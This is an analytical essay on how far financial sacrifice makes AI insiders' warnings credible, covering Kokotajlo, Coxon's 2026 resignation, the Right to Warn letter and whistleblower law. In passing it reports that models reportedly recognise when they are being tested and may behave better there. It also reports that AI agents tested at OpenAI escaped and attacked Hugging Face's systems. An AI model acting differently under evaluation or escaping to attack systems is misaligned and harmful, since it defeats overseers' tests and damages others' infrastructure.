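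A loss of $1.7 million proves less if the person hardly notices it. Someone with $50 million would be giving up 3.4% of her wealth, while Kokotajlo put his own loss at 85% or more. Economists often assume, as a rough approximation, that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. Losing 85% is about 2.7 halvings and losing 3.4% is about a twentieth of one, so by this measure Kokotajlo's loss was about 55 times as painful.

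Kokotajlo's sacrifice was large, but describing it as 85% of his net worth probably overstates it, because net worth leaves out future earnings. An experienced AI researcher can expect to earn a lot in his next job, which makes losing his savings easier to bear than it would be for a retired person.

His beliefs may also have made the money worth less to him. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI will make money useless within ten years has less reason to save for old age. That makes his sacrifice less heroic but can make it a better signal, since only a sincere believer would discount money for this reason. This is a form of Spence's condition that a signal cost less for those who have the quality it is supposed to reveal. But someone who expects AI to transform the economy might also expect OpenAI's shares to rise sharply, and then refusing would cost him more.

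### From sincere to right

Even if Kokotajlo was certainly sincere, his warning could be wrong. To see how much sincerity adds, go back to the 105 people who refused to sign. Suppose that sincere warners are right 40% of the time and insincere ones 30% of the time. (An insincere warning can be true by luck, or because the speaker repeats what better-informed people think.)

Before anyone refuses, the chance that a warning is right is 35%, the average of 40% for sincere people and 30% for insincere ones. Among the refusers, 40 of the 100 sincere people are right, as are 1.5 of the 5 insincere ones on average, which makes 41.5 out of 105, or about 39.5%. The refusal raises the chance that the warner is sincere by 45 percentage points, but the chance that the warning is right by less than five. Even perfect proof of sincerity would raise the chance that the warning is right only to 40%.

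Sincerity is stronger evidence of accuracy if the warner has private knowledge of what she is warning about. The table below keeps insincere warners at 30% and varies the rest.

| Invented assumption about sincere warners | Belief in the warning before the refusal | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|
| Right 40% of the time | 35% | 39.5% |
| Right 60% of the time, because they know more | 45% | 58.6% |
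| Right 80% of the time, because they saw the problem themselves | 55% | 77.6% |
| Right 40% of the time; 16% of those who are right refuse to sign, and 6% of those who are mistaken | 35% | 62.4% |
| Right 40% of the time; 7% of those who are right refuse to sign, and 12% of those who are mistaken | 35% | 28.1% |

In the last two rows, 10% of sincere people overall still refuse, but their willingness to give up money depends on whether they are right. People who have seen alarming evidence might be more willing to give up money than people with a vague worry, in which case a refusal would be strong evidence of the danger. But if the mistaken people are more fervent, a refusal should make an outsider *less* inclined to believe the warning, even though it makes her more confident that the warner is sincere.

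Kokotajlo's financial sacrifice supports what he reported about OpenAI much more than what he predicted about the world. He said that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. He worked there for about two years and could see this for himself, so if he is sincere he is probably right, or close to it. He also said that the world was not ready for AI systems near human-level intelligence. Forecasting AI was his job, and he may have seen research that outsiders had not, but he could not observe the future as he could the company's procedures.

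Suppose two researchers leave the same company, each giving up $1.7 million to be free to speak. One says the company is racing towards catastrophe. The other says the danger is largely imaginary and the company's safety rules are holding back a technology that could save lives. Their losses are equally good evidence of sincerity, but at least one of the researchers is wrong. To choose between them, a listener has to consider what each could see from their job, how good their arguments are, and how their earlier predictions turned out.

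If many people gave up money to warn of danger and hardly anyone did so to say that things are fine, that would be some evidence of what insiders believe. But fewer people would bother to give up a fortune to offer reassurance, so the numbers could be lopsided even if most insiders weren't worried.

People can give up money for a belief they sincerely hold and still be wrong. Harold Camping, a preacher and co-founder of the Family Radio network, predicted that the rapture would come on May 21, 2011 and the end of the world that October (Religioscope, *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs*, 2013). Before the May date, the economists Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues tested whether his followers really believed this by offering them prizes payable either before or after May 21 (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012).

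The design relies on the same logic as Spence's. A person who is certain she will be gone by June should prefer a small sum in May to almost any sum later, while someone who only claims to believe it has good reason to wait for the larger prize. Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the group held "extreme, sincere beliefs", which did not shift when the size of the prizes changed. The group's prediction for May 21 nevertheless turned out to be false.

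Few warners will have their sincerity tested as directly as these believers did, and the believers were wrong. One could fairly reply that AI researchers have much better grounds, since an OpenAI researcher works with the systems in question, whereas Camping's followers had no special access to evidence about the end of the world. But then the reason to believe the researcher is what he knows, and his lost money only assures the listener that he is reporting it honestly.

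People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for jobs in AI safety and governance, and they may then resign in alarm because of fears they had before they joined. Suppose a company employs 40 safety researchers, and every year three of them quit with a public warning, whatever they find there. Outsiders would learn nothing about the company from three warnings in a year, though they might learn a good deal from ten.

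Kokotajlo was a governance researcher, so the objection applies to him. His general view of AI's dangers may well predate the job. But he was willing to work at OpenAI in 2022, and he later wrote that he had "lost confidence" in it, which implies that he once had some. His time there is the most likely reason he changed his mind about the company.

The colleagues who stay at an AI company are also a biased sample, because those who worry most are more likely to have left and those who remain have unvested shares to protect. Outsiders who give the warnings less weight because pessimists apply for safety jobs should, for similar reasons, give less weight to reassurances from those who stayed.

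### How audiences react to speakers who pay or surprise them

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In an early study, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had a convicted criminal argue either for or against giving the courts more power. He was much more persuasive when he argued for it, since a criminal had nothing obvious to gain from more powerful courts.

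Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) separated two reasons for distrusting a speaker. Wood's master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), describes the experiment. Participants read about a town whose main industry was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

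When the lawyer told a friendly audience what it wanted to hear, participants suspected a "reporting bias", meaning he might not be saying what he really thought. They rated him insincere, and he persuaded them less. When he had an environmentalist background, they suspected a "knowledge bias", meaning his past had given him a slanted view of the facts. They considered him sincere, but gave his speech less credit than the same speech from a man with ties to industry.

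Giving up money counters the suspicion of reporting bias, because a departing employee who only wanted to please or profit could have signed. It doesn't counter the suspicion of knowledge bias. Like the environmentalist lawyer, a safety researcher who says that AI is dangerous may seem to an audience both honest and slanted. On this evidence, a researcher who had always dismissed the danger and then changed her mind should be more persuasive, even if she lost nothing.

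In another test in Wood's thesis, 288 women studying psychology read two interviews with a student called Jim. In the first, he took a strong stand for or against free speech. In the second, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always opposing the reader's own view. A control group read only the second interview.

Readers thought Jim less biased when his view on pornography clashed with his view on free speech, and equally sincere either way. The effect on their own opinions was weak: it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (F = 2.57) and passed only a more lenient one-sided test, which Wood defended because earlier studies had predicted the direction. Neither version of Jim persuaded readers reliably better or worse than the control did. This is modest support from within the same research group, since Wood also co-wrote the 1978 study, and some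 earlier studies by others had failed to find the expected effect.

Readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was surprising. Wood attributes this to readers feeling less need to examine what he said once they had decided he was unbiased. If people react the same way to a financial sacrifice, they could examine the reasons behind a warning less carefully. But an earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite on subjects that mattered more to students, such as the job market they would face after graduating, so the effect may not apply to people who take AI risk seriously.

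More recent work starts from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2009 theory of "credibility-enhancing displays". These are actions that a person would have good reason to avoid if she did not hold the belief she professes. In the standard example, a person says that a wild mushroom is safe to eat, and her neighbours have much more reason to trust her if she eats it herself.

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, tested the idea on a campaign to get Connecticut households to install solar panels. Each town had a volunteer organiser, and most organisers did not install panels through the programme themselves. In the version published in *Nature* in 2018, which covers 58 towns, those who did recruited 62.8% more residents than those who did not.

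Keener organisers might both install panels and recruit harder, so the researchers also compared organisers by whether their roofs were suitable for panels, which had nothing to do with keenness. The effect remained. They then ran three preregistered experiments in which a total of 1,805 people were randomly assigned to read about different organisers. In one experiment, 200 participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to install panels. The average was 5.06 if the organiser had installed them and 3.97 if he had not.

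Another experiment tested why, this time also telling its 399 participants what the organiser had said about solar power in private. The average was 4.89 for an organiser who had not installed panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 for one who had installed them but privately thought them a poor idea. Kraft-Todd and colleagues concluded that the action persuades people mainly by showing them what the speaker believes.

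These experiments measured persuasion and did not test whether speakers who make sacrifices are right more often. For Kokotajlo, they suggest that his resignation email and his earlier appeal to Altman could persuade people of his sincerity about as well as the lost shares did, if people accepted them as genuine. In the mushroom example, eating the mushroom both reveals the eater's opinion of it and tests it, because everyone can see whether she falls ill. Kokotajlo risked his savings by refusing to sign, but nothing that happened to them could show whether AI was dangerous.

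## Jacob Coxon's resignation: a partial sacrifice

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. He did most of that work at OpenAI and the last four months of it at Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

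Kokotajlo expected to lose shares he had already earned, but he kept them. Coxon lost his Anthropic shares, but he had not yet earned any of them, and he still owned equity in OpenAI.

Coxon worried about AI before his career began. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that at school he came across *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how a rogue AI could threaten humanity. But he spent three years making models more capable, and his former colleague Will DePue called him a "normal researcher". Audiences therefore have less reason to suspect him of a slanted view than they would a career safety researcher.

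### What he alleged and what he did not

Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

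Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said many executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private, and he insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the post.

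Coxon was worried about what competition would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He did not allege any particular incident, broken rule or cover-up, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His charge of irresponsibility against Anthropic is therefore a judgement about the race it had joined, and people who know the same facts can reject it.

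He did describe one thing from his daily work, telling Mills that models now "know when they're being tested" and think about it. If so, a model could behave well in a safety test and worse elsewhere, so good test results would be less reassuring.

The headline on Huamani's story refers to what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but he spent more than two of those years at OpenAI and only a few months at Anthropic, so his criticism of Anthropic rests on much less experience. Coxon himself puts his time at Anthropic at four months, but it may have been shorter. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he joined in July and mentions critics who say he was there for six weeks.

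### Shares lost, shares never earned and shares kept

Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon "gave up his shares in Anthropic", and added, "That shows he's putting his money where his mouth is." NDTV described him as walking away from a potentially significant payoff. Neither description is false, but both could suggest that he handed back shares he already owned.

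Coxon had no vested equity at Anthropic to give up, because he left two months before the end of its six-month wait for vesting. He lost the prospect of earning his grant, but nobody has published its value. His remaining stake was his OpenAI equity, also of unknown value.

The size of his sacrifice depends on what he would otherwise have done. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had granted him $4 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years subject to the six-month wait, and that the price stayed flat. If he would otherwise have stayed all four years, resigning cost him $4 million in equity, though he would have had to earn it through years of work he now objected to. If he would otherwise have waited two months before resigning, he gave up only the first eighth of the grant, or $500,000.

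The smaller figure, $500,000, is more revealing. Few people would leave two months before receiving that much if they could just as easily leave afterwards, whereas many people who don't fear human extinction forfeit unvested shares to leave jobs they dislike. Coxon also had a particular reason to wait, because Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list on the stock market as early as mid-October and, going by the dates he gave, his first shares would have vested in early November.

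If he actually joined in July, he left about four months before he would have received his first shares, and the timing of his departure is weaker evidence of urgency. He might also have left early for another reason, such as disliking the job, although no one has reported one.

His OpenAI equity may also have cushioned the loss. If he held $3 million in equity, missing a $500,000 payment would have left him with about 14% less than he could have had, compared with 71% less if he held $200,000. Outsiders don't know how much he lost or how much equity he held, so they cannot compare his sacrifice with Kokotajlo's.

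According to Stanciuc, Coxon said he was leaving the AI industry altogether. For a 27-year-old with three years' experience at two leading companies, that could easily cost him more than losing the shares. But he can change his mind about leaving, whereas he cannot get the Anthropic grant back.

Coxon's case also differs from that of Kokotajlo, who had to risk his shares for the right to criticise OpenAI. Coxon lost his grant by leaving, and would have lost it even if he had said nothing. So the loss mainly shows that he no longer wanted to work at Anthropic.

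### Which way the OpenAI shares pull

Forlini thought that giving up the Anthropic shares shielded Coxon from the criticism that he stood to make millions from Anthropic's listing. It did, but Coxon owned part of OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing, reportedly at more than $1 trillion.

He wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably hurt OpenAI badly. But his warning could also have raised the value of his shares by attracting investors.

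Suppose he owned $1 million of OpenAI equity and his posts raised the chance of a ban by one percentage point. If a ban would halve the value of the shares, that costs him $5,000 on average. If the publicity also raised OpenAI's valuation by half a percent, he gains $5,000, which cancels the loss. Slightly different guesses would give a net gain or a net loss, but on any plausible guess the amount is small compared with what he could have had by staying until November.

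Coxon held shares only in OpenAI, and he attacked Anthropic, its direct rival, weeks before Anthropic's listing. But he also said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger and that OpenAI's staff had not taken it in. This weakens the case of a reader who might suspect him of trying to promote OpenAI.

### The colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

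Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. Newport's *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* quotes him as writing that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, in the next few years. In his experience, more senior employees were more concerned. He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

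Of Coxon's claims, these replies most supported the one about what insiders believe. Until then, readers had only his word for what people said in private. Hubinger and Marks were stating their own views, and both held senior positions. But the people who replied were a handful of volunteers from a company of thousands, and colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating may have kept quiet.

But many other employees had already expressed concern. In July 2026, staff at several leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to deliberately slow AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Nolan counted more than 1,300. A person can want such tools without expecting extinction, but the letter makes it hard to dismiss Coxon, Hubinger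 and Marks as eccentrics.

The replies are weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon worked at the same company and knew much of the same research, so their agreement counts for less than if they had investigated separately. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate, and he did not show how he arrived at it, though it is not unusual. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of it.

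Hubinger's number also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", which most readers took to mean about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, which Hubinger may well not believe, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, which is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

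Hubinger's most useful statement was about the missing plan. He leads the relevant research at Anthropic, so he was describing the current state of his own field rather than predicting its future, and his description was unflattering to his employer.

Hubinger and Marks could be suspected of hype in a way that Coxon could not, since they still worked for Anthropic, which pays partly in shares and was about to sell some to the public. But telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its future products is an unlikely way to raise its share price. Speaking out probably did not take great courage either, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about AI, and its chief executive soon agreed with Coxon too.

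Hubinger and Marks also showed that Coxon could have said most of what he said without resigning. All three saw grave danger, but only Coxon concluded that he should stop working at Anthropic. His resignation is therefore evidence of how he judged a separate question, whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company or outside it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World suggested that he might have done more by staying to help Anthropic with its safety problems. Coxon would presumably reply that this reasoning keeps everyone in the race.

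### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not immediately reply to Huamani's outlet, the Associated Press. Its statement to CBS referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and paddo dismisses that statement as boilerplate. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded more fully in an essay published on September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which opens with two of Coxon's concerns. One was AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic". The other was an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

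Coxon and Amodei disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and that no private company should decide by itself to start the final stage of the race. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and under his plan Anthropic would set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. paddo wrote that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is harsh, since Amodei conceded the danger shortly before listing his company, but he accepted Coxon's premise while keeping the policy that Coxon had resigned over.

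### The critics

The most common complaint was that Coxon had offered no evidence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and said nobody could correct negligence unless he gave specific instances of it. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he had revealed no private information about their practices. Forlini, who quotes them both, wanted screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs.

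Krietzberg is right that "whistleblower", the word in the headline of Mills's story, is misleading. Coxon says he saw no compromise of safety at his last employer, so he has not exposed wrongdoing there. Confidentiality obligations would probably have kept him from posting internal emails, but that does not make his general worry a specific one.

Forlini goes too far when she writes that he did not say what anyone should do. Besides the temporary ban, he called for international cooperation in a Fox News interview on September 9, arguing that an arms race would be disastrous. Those proposals are broad, but The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* interprets them as a call for governments to regulate AI and slow it down, and objects to them for that reason.

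Others thought the resignation looked staged. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes of it going up. Coxon had evidently arranged the coverage in advance, as people with something to announce often do. He may still have been sincere, but the planning shows that he expected and wanted attention, so fame is one possible reward to weigh against the shares he lost.

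Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, disputes the forecast. He recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that the Hugging Face attack is a good guide to the near future, and that companies on their present course will cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Coxon's shares are not evidence for either side of that disagreement.

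### Why so many people listened

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, drew about 6 million in May 2024 when he left OpenAI and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, reached an audience of only about a million when he resigned in February 2026. His two-page, footnoted letter warned that "the world is in peril" and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Lichtenberg and Tech Brew, 2026). He planned to study poetry, according to the same reports. He had presumably been at Anthropic long enough for some of his shares to vest, though his holdings are not public. That would mean he gave up less equity than Coxon by resigning, but it gives no reason to think he was less sincere.

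The lost shares cannot explain most of the difference in reach, because Coxon's post already had more than 115 million views when Mills reported the loss. According to paddo, the decisive factor was that people still working at the companies confirmed what Coxon had written. Forlini and Lichtenberg also point to the public mood, after a summer in which AI models had broken into real computer systems and opposition to data centers had grown. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing. That opposition may help explain why people were ready to listen, but the survey did not measure whether Coxon changed anyone's mind.

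Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views do not make Coxon more likely to be right than Sharma.

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Sanders had been working on the bill before Coxon resigned.

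## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and the attempt to make speaking cheaper

Because of OpenAI's exit agreement, Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's wealth to be free to criticise the company. On June 4, 2024, eighteen days after Vox exposed that agreement, he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to let staff speak about risks without being penalised.

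The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public, and the signatories thought the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They argued that until governments can oversee the companies properly, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking.

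The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles, and three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the request. The signatories did not accuse any company of a particular incident or describe any particular model.

### What the four principles would change

1. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it "by hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had conceded much of this two weeks earlier, but "hindering" covers more than cancelling shares. It would also stop a company from shutting critics out of a tender offer, which OpenAI had not ruled out. CNBC reported that in at least two of its tender offers, OpenAI had let former employees sell no more than $2 million of shares, against $10 million for current staff.
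2. A company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. An employee who thought a model was dangerous could then go over her manager's head without giving her name, and would not have to take the company's word that nobody could trace her.
3. A company would let staff raise concerns about risk in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. An employee could say that the company was rushing its safety tests, but could not explain how the model worked.
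4. A company would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Where an adequate anonymous process existed, staff would have to try it first. Where none existed, they could go straight to the public.

The first three principles would mostly let employees state their conclusions. Only the fourth would let the public see the evidence, and it drew most of the objections.

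### Who signed, and what they risked

| Group | Named | Anonymous | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | Their jobs, their unvested equity and possibly the chance to sell vested shares |
| OpenAI, former | 5 (Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler) | 2 | The chance to sell any shares they still held; legal action if they broke confidentiality |
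| Google DeepMind, current | 1 (Neel Nanda) | 0 | His job and unvested equity |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 (Ramana Kumar) | 0 | Probably little money, since Google's shares trade publicly and a leaver can sell them freely |

Six of the eleven signers from OpenAI stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked there. Signing anonymously is less risky than signing by name, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly the signer feels. But it suggests that the signer expected trouble.

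The former employees who signed by name risked less money than Kokotajlo had in April, because OpenAI had since promised not to cancel anyone's vested units. Nanda risked his job at DeepMind, but he wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about there or at Anthropic, his former employer. He signed because he thought any company building such powerful technology should have to earn the public's trust. His signature is therefore evidence that he believed in the letter's principles, not that either company had a hidden problem.

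Aschenbrenner is not among the seven named signatories. He could be one of the two anonymous former OpenAI employees, but nothing suggests it, and he had little reason to hide his name because he was publicly describing his dismissal from OpenAI that same month.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law did not cover them

Suppose an AI company plans to spend two weeks testing a new model for dangerous abilities, then cuts the tests to two days because a competitor is about to launch. In 2024, no American law required the tests, so an employee who reported the cut to the authorities would have been reporting something legal. Most whistleblower laws would not have stopped the company from firing her for doing so.

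*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes legal protections that vary by employer, type of wrongdoing and state. One federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it covers only government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports that someone has broken the law, though New York is an exception.

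The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, may protect employees of publicly traded companies, but only if they report matters such as securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. It did not protect OpenAI's employees in 2024, because the company was privately held. Even at a publicly traded company, the Act would cover only some warnings. An employee who reported that the company had lied to investors about having a safeguard could be reporting fraud, but one who reported poor safeguards that the company had truthfully disclosed to them would not be.

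Hilton gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example of the gap. The framework was OpenAI's own published set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. Hilton thought it well drafted, but it was voluntary. If OpenAI broke the rules, an employee who noticed could tell only OpenAI, and the public had no good way to find out.

### OpenAI's answer and the dispute over trust

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and others, but she did not accept the four principles. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* recounts that a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members. The committee gave safety concerns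 a more senior audience, though still within the company.

Some of the criticism came from people who shared the signatories' worries. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in some form but called the fourth principle "obviously crazy". He objected that people working on safety would have "carte blanche" to decide for themselves what to disclose and when. He also said that confidential information from a leading AI company could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

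Achiam also worried about trust inside the companies. In his experience, staff had always been free to talk publicly about the dangers of AI, with their leaders' support, as long as nobody shared confidential information. He feared that if safety researchers claimed a right to publish what they heard, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and the researchers would have less influence over the products they were worried about.

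Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this did not have to happen. Colleagues had asked for her views on ethical problems before launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example answers only part of the objection, since employees who can argue against a launch in a meeting may still not be free to publish the minutes. Askell also said that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy, which is closer to the second principle than to the fourth.

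Saunders and Ziegler defended the fourth principle as a way to get companies to build a proper internal process, since a company could keep employees from going to the press by giving them a better way to raise concerns. The letter's text supports this reading and also asks staff not to release confidential information unnecessarily, so "carte blanche" is too strong. But the letter does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Achiam's worry largely stands if the employee decides, but leaving the decision to the company would mean the principle protects hardly anyone.

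One compromise would be for a company to promise never to take a whistleblower's vested shares or sue her for damages, while keeping the right to dismiss her. Dismissal would not ruin her, but the risk of it would discourage her from breaking a confidence lightly.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained instead that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories could answer that their confidentiality agreements barred them from giving details, which was the point of the letter. That is a fair explanation, but it gave readers no more evidence.

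### One expensive warning or several cheap ones

If the signatories got what they wanted, a warning would be weaker evidence that the person giving it was sincere, because someone with a grudge could speak as easily as someone frightened about AI. But more people would speak, and outsiders could compare what they said.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is ignoring a serious danger. A researcher then warns about the danger, even though speaking out is expensive. If she was four times as likely to do so when the danger was real as when it wasn't, her warning raises the outsider's estimate to 50%.

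When researchers have little to lose by speaking, each has a 40% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. A warning is now only twice as likely if the danger is real, so one warning would raise the estimate from 20% to 33%. But if five researchers who reach their views separately all warn, the odds of danger are multiplied by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. They rise from 1 to 4 to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. On these numbers, five such warnings are much stronger evidence than one from a researcher with a lot to lose.

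The result depends heavily on each researcher deciding independently. If they instead read the same essays, ate lunch together and agreed to act as a group, all five would speak whenever any one of them was willing to.

| What the outsider hears | Estimated chance of danger |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One expensive warning | 50% |
| One cheap warning, with no news of anyone else | 33% |
| Five cheap warnings, certainly independent | 89% |
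| Five cheap warnings, with a 1% chance that the five acted as a group | 60% |
| Five cheap warnings, with a 10% chance that they acted as a group | 38% |
| Five cheap, independent warnings, while five equally free colleagues stay silent | 65% |

Even if the danger were real, five people deciding independently would all speak only about 1% of the time. So when all five do speak, an outsider has to take seriously the possibility that they acted as a group, and even a small chance of this greatly weakens their warnings as evidence.

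Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from one company, several had worked on AI safety, and all signed the same text, so the letter does not represent thirteen independent opinions. It is good evidence that a group of insiders considered the existing protections inadequate. It adds little to the case that AI is dangerous beyond what one or two of the signatories could have supplied alone.

Shared opinions matter less when people report specific events. Three researchers who read the same essays may well all say that AI could be catastrophic, whatever their company is doing. They are much less likely to report separately that the company skipped a particular safety review in a particular week unless it did. So outsiders would learn most from protections that let employees describe what they saw. They would learn less from permission to voice general alarm, which many employees already had.

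The July 2026 open letter on slowing AI development shows how many more employees will sign a warning when the risk is low. In 2024, four current OpenAI employees signed a public letter, all anonymously. In 2026, 394 signed, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The company's chief scientist was among them, so a junior colleague could hardly have thought it dangerous to add her name. A single signature therefore tells us little about how worried the signer was, but the total is strong evidence that many people at OpenAI wanted a way to slow down.

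Even without a financial penalty, former employees can have reasons to stay quiet. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed the exit agreement. She sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest, and said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. In her experience, confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to seem neutral, and the companies' informal power did more to hold back criticism. A company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, for example, or can make life harder for her friends who still work there.

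### What the law had changed by late 2026

California went furthest in the United States with SB 53, enacted in September 2025, which regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models and protects some of their employees. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. It protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they come from "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

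The second group is small, and its boundaries are unclear. Jacob Coxon probably would not have belonged to it, because he trained models at Anthropic and did not assess their risks. Contractors do not qualify either, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic supported the bill.

The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An employee who expected a model to injure 30 people would not meet this definition and would need protection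 from another law.

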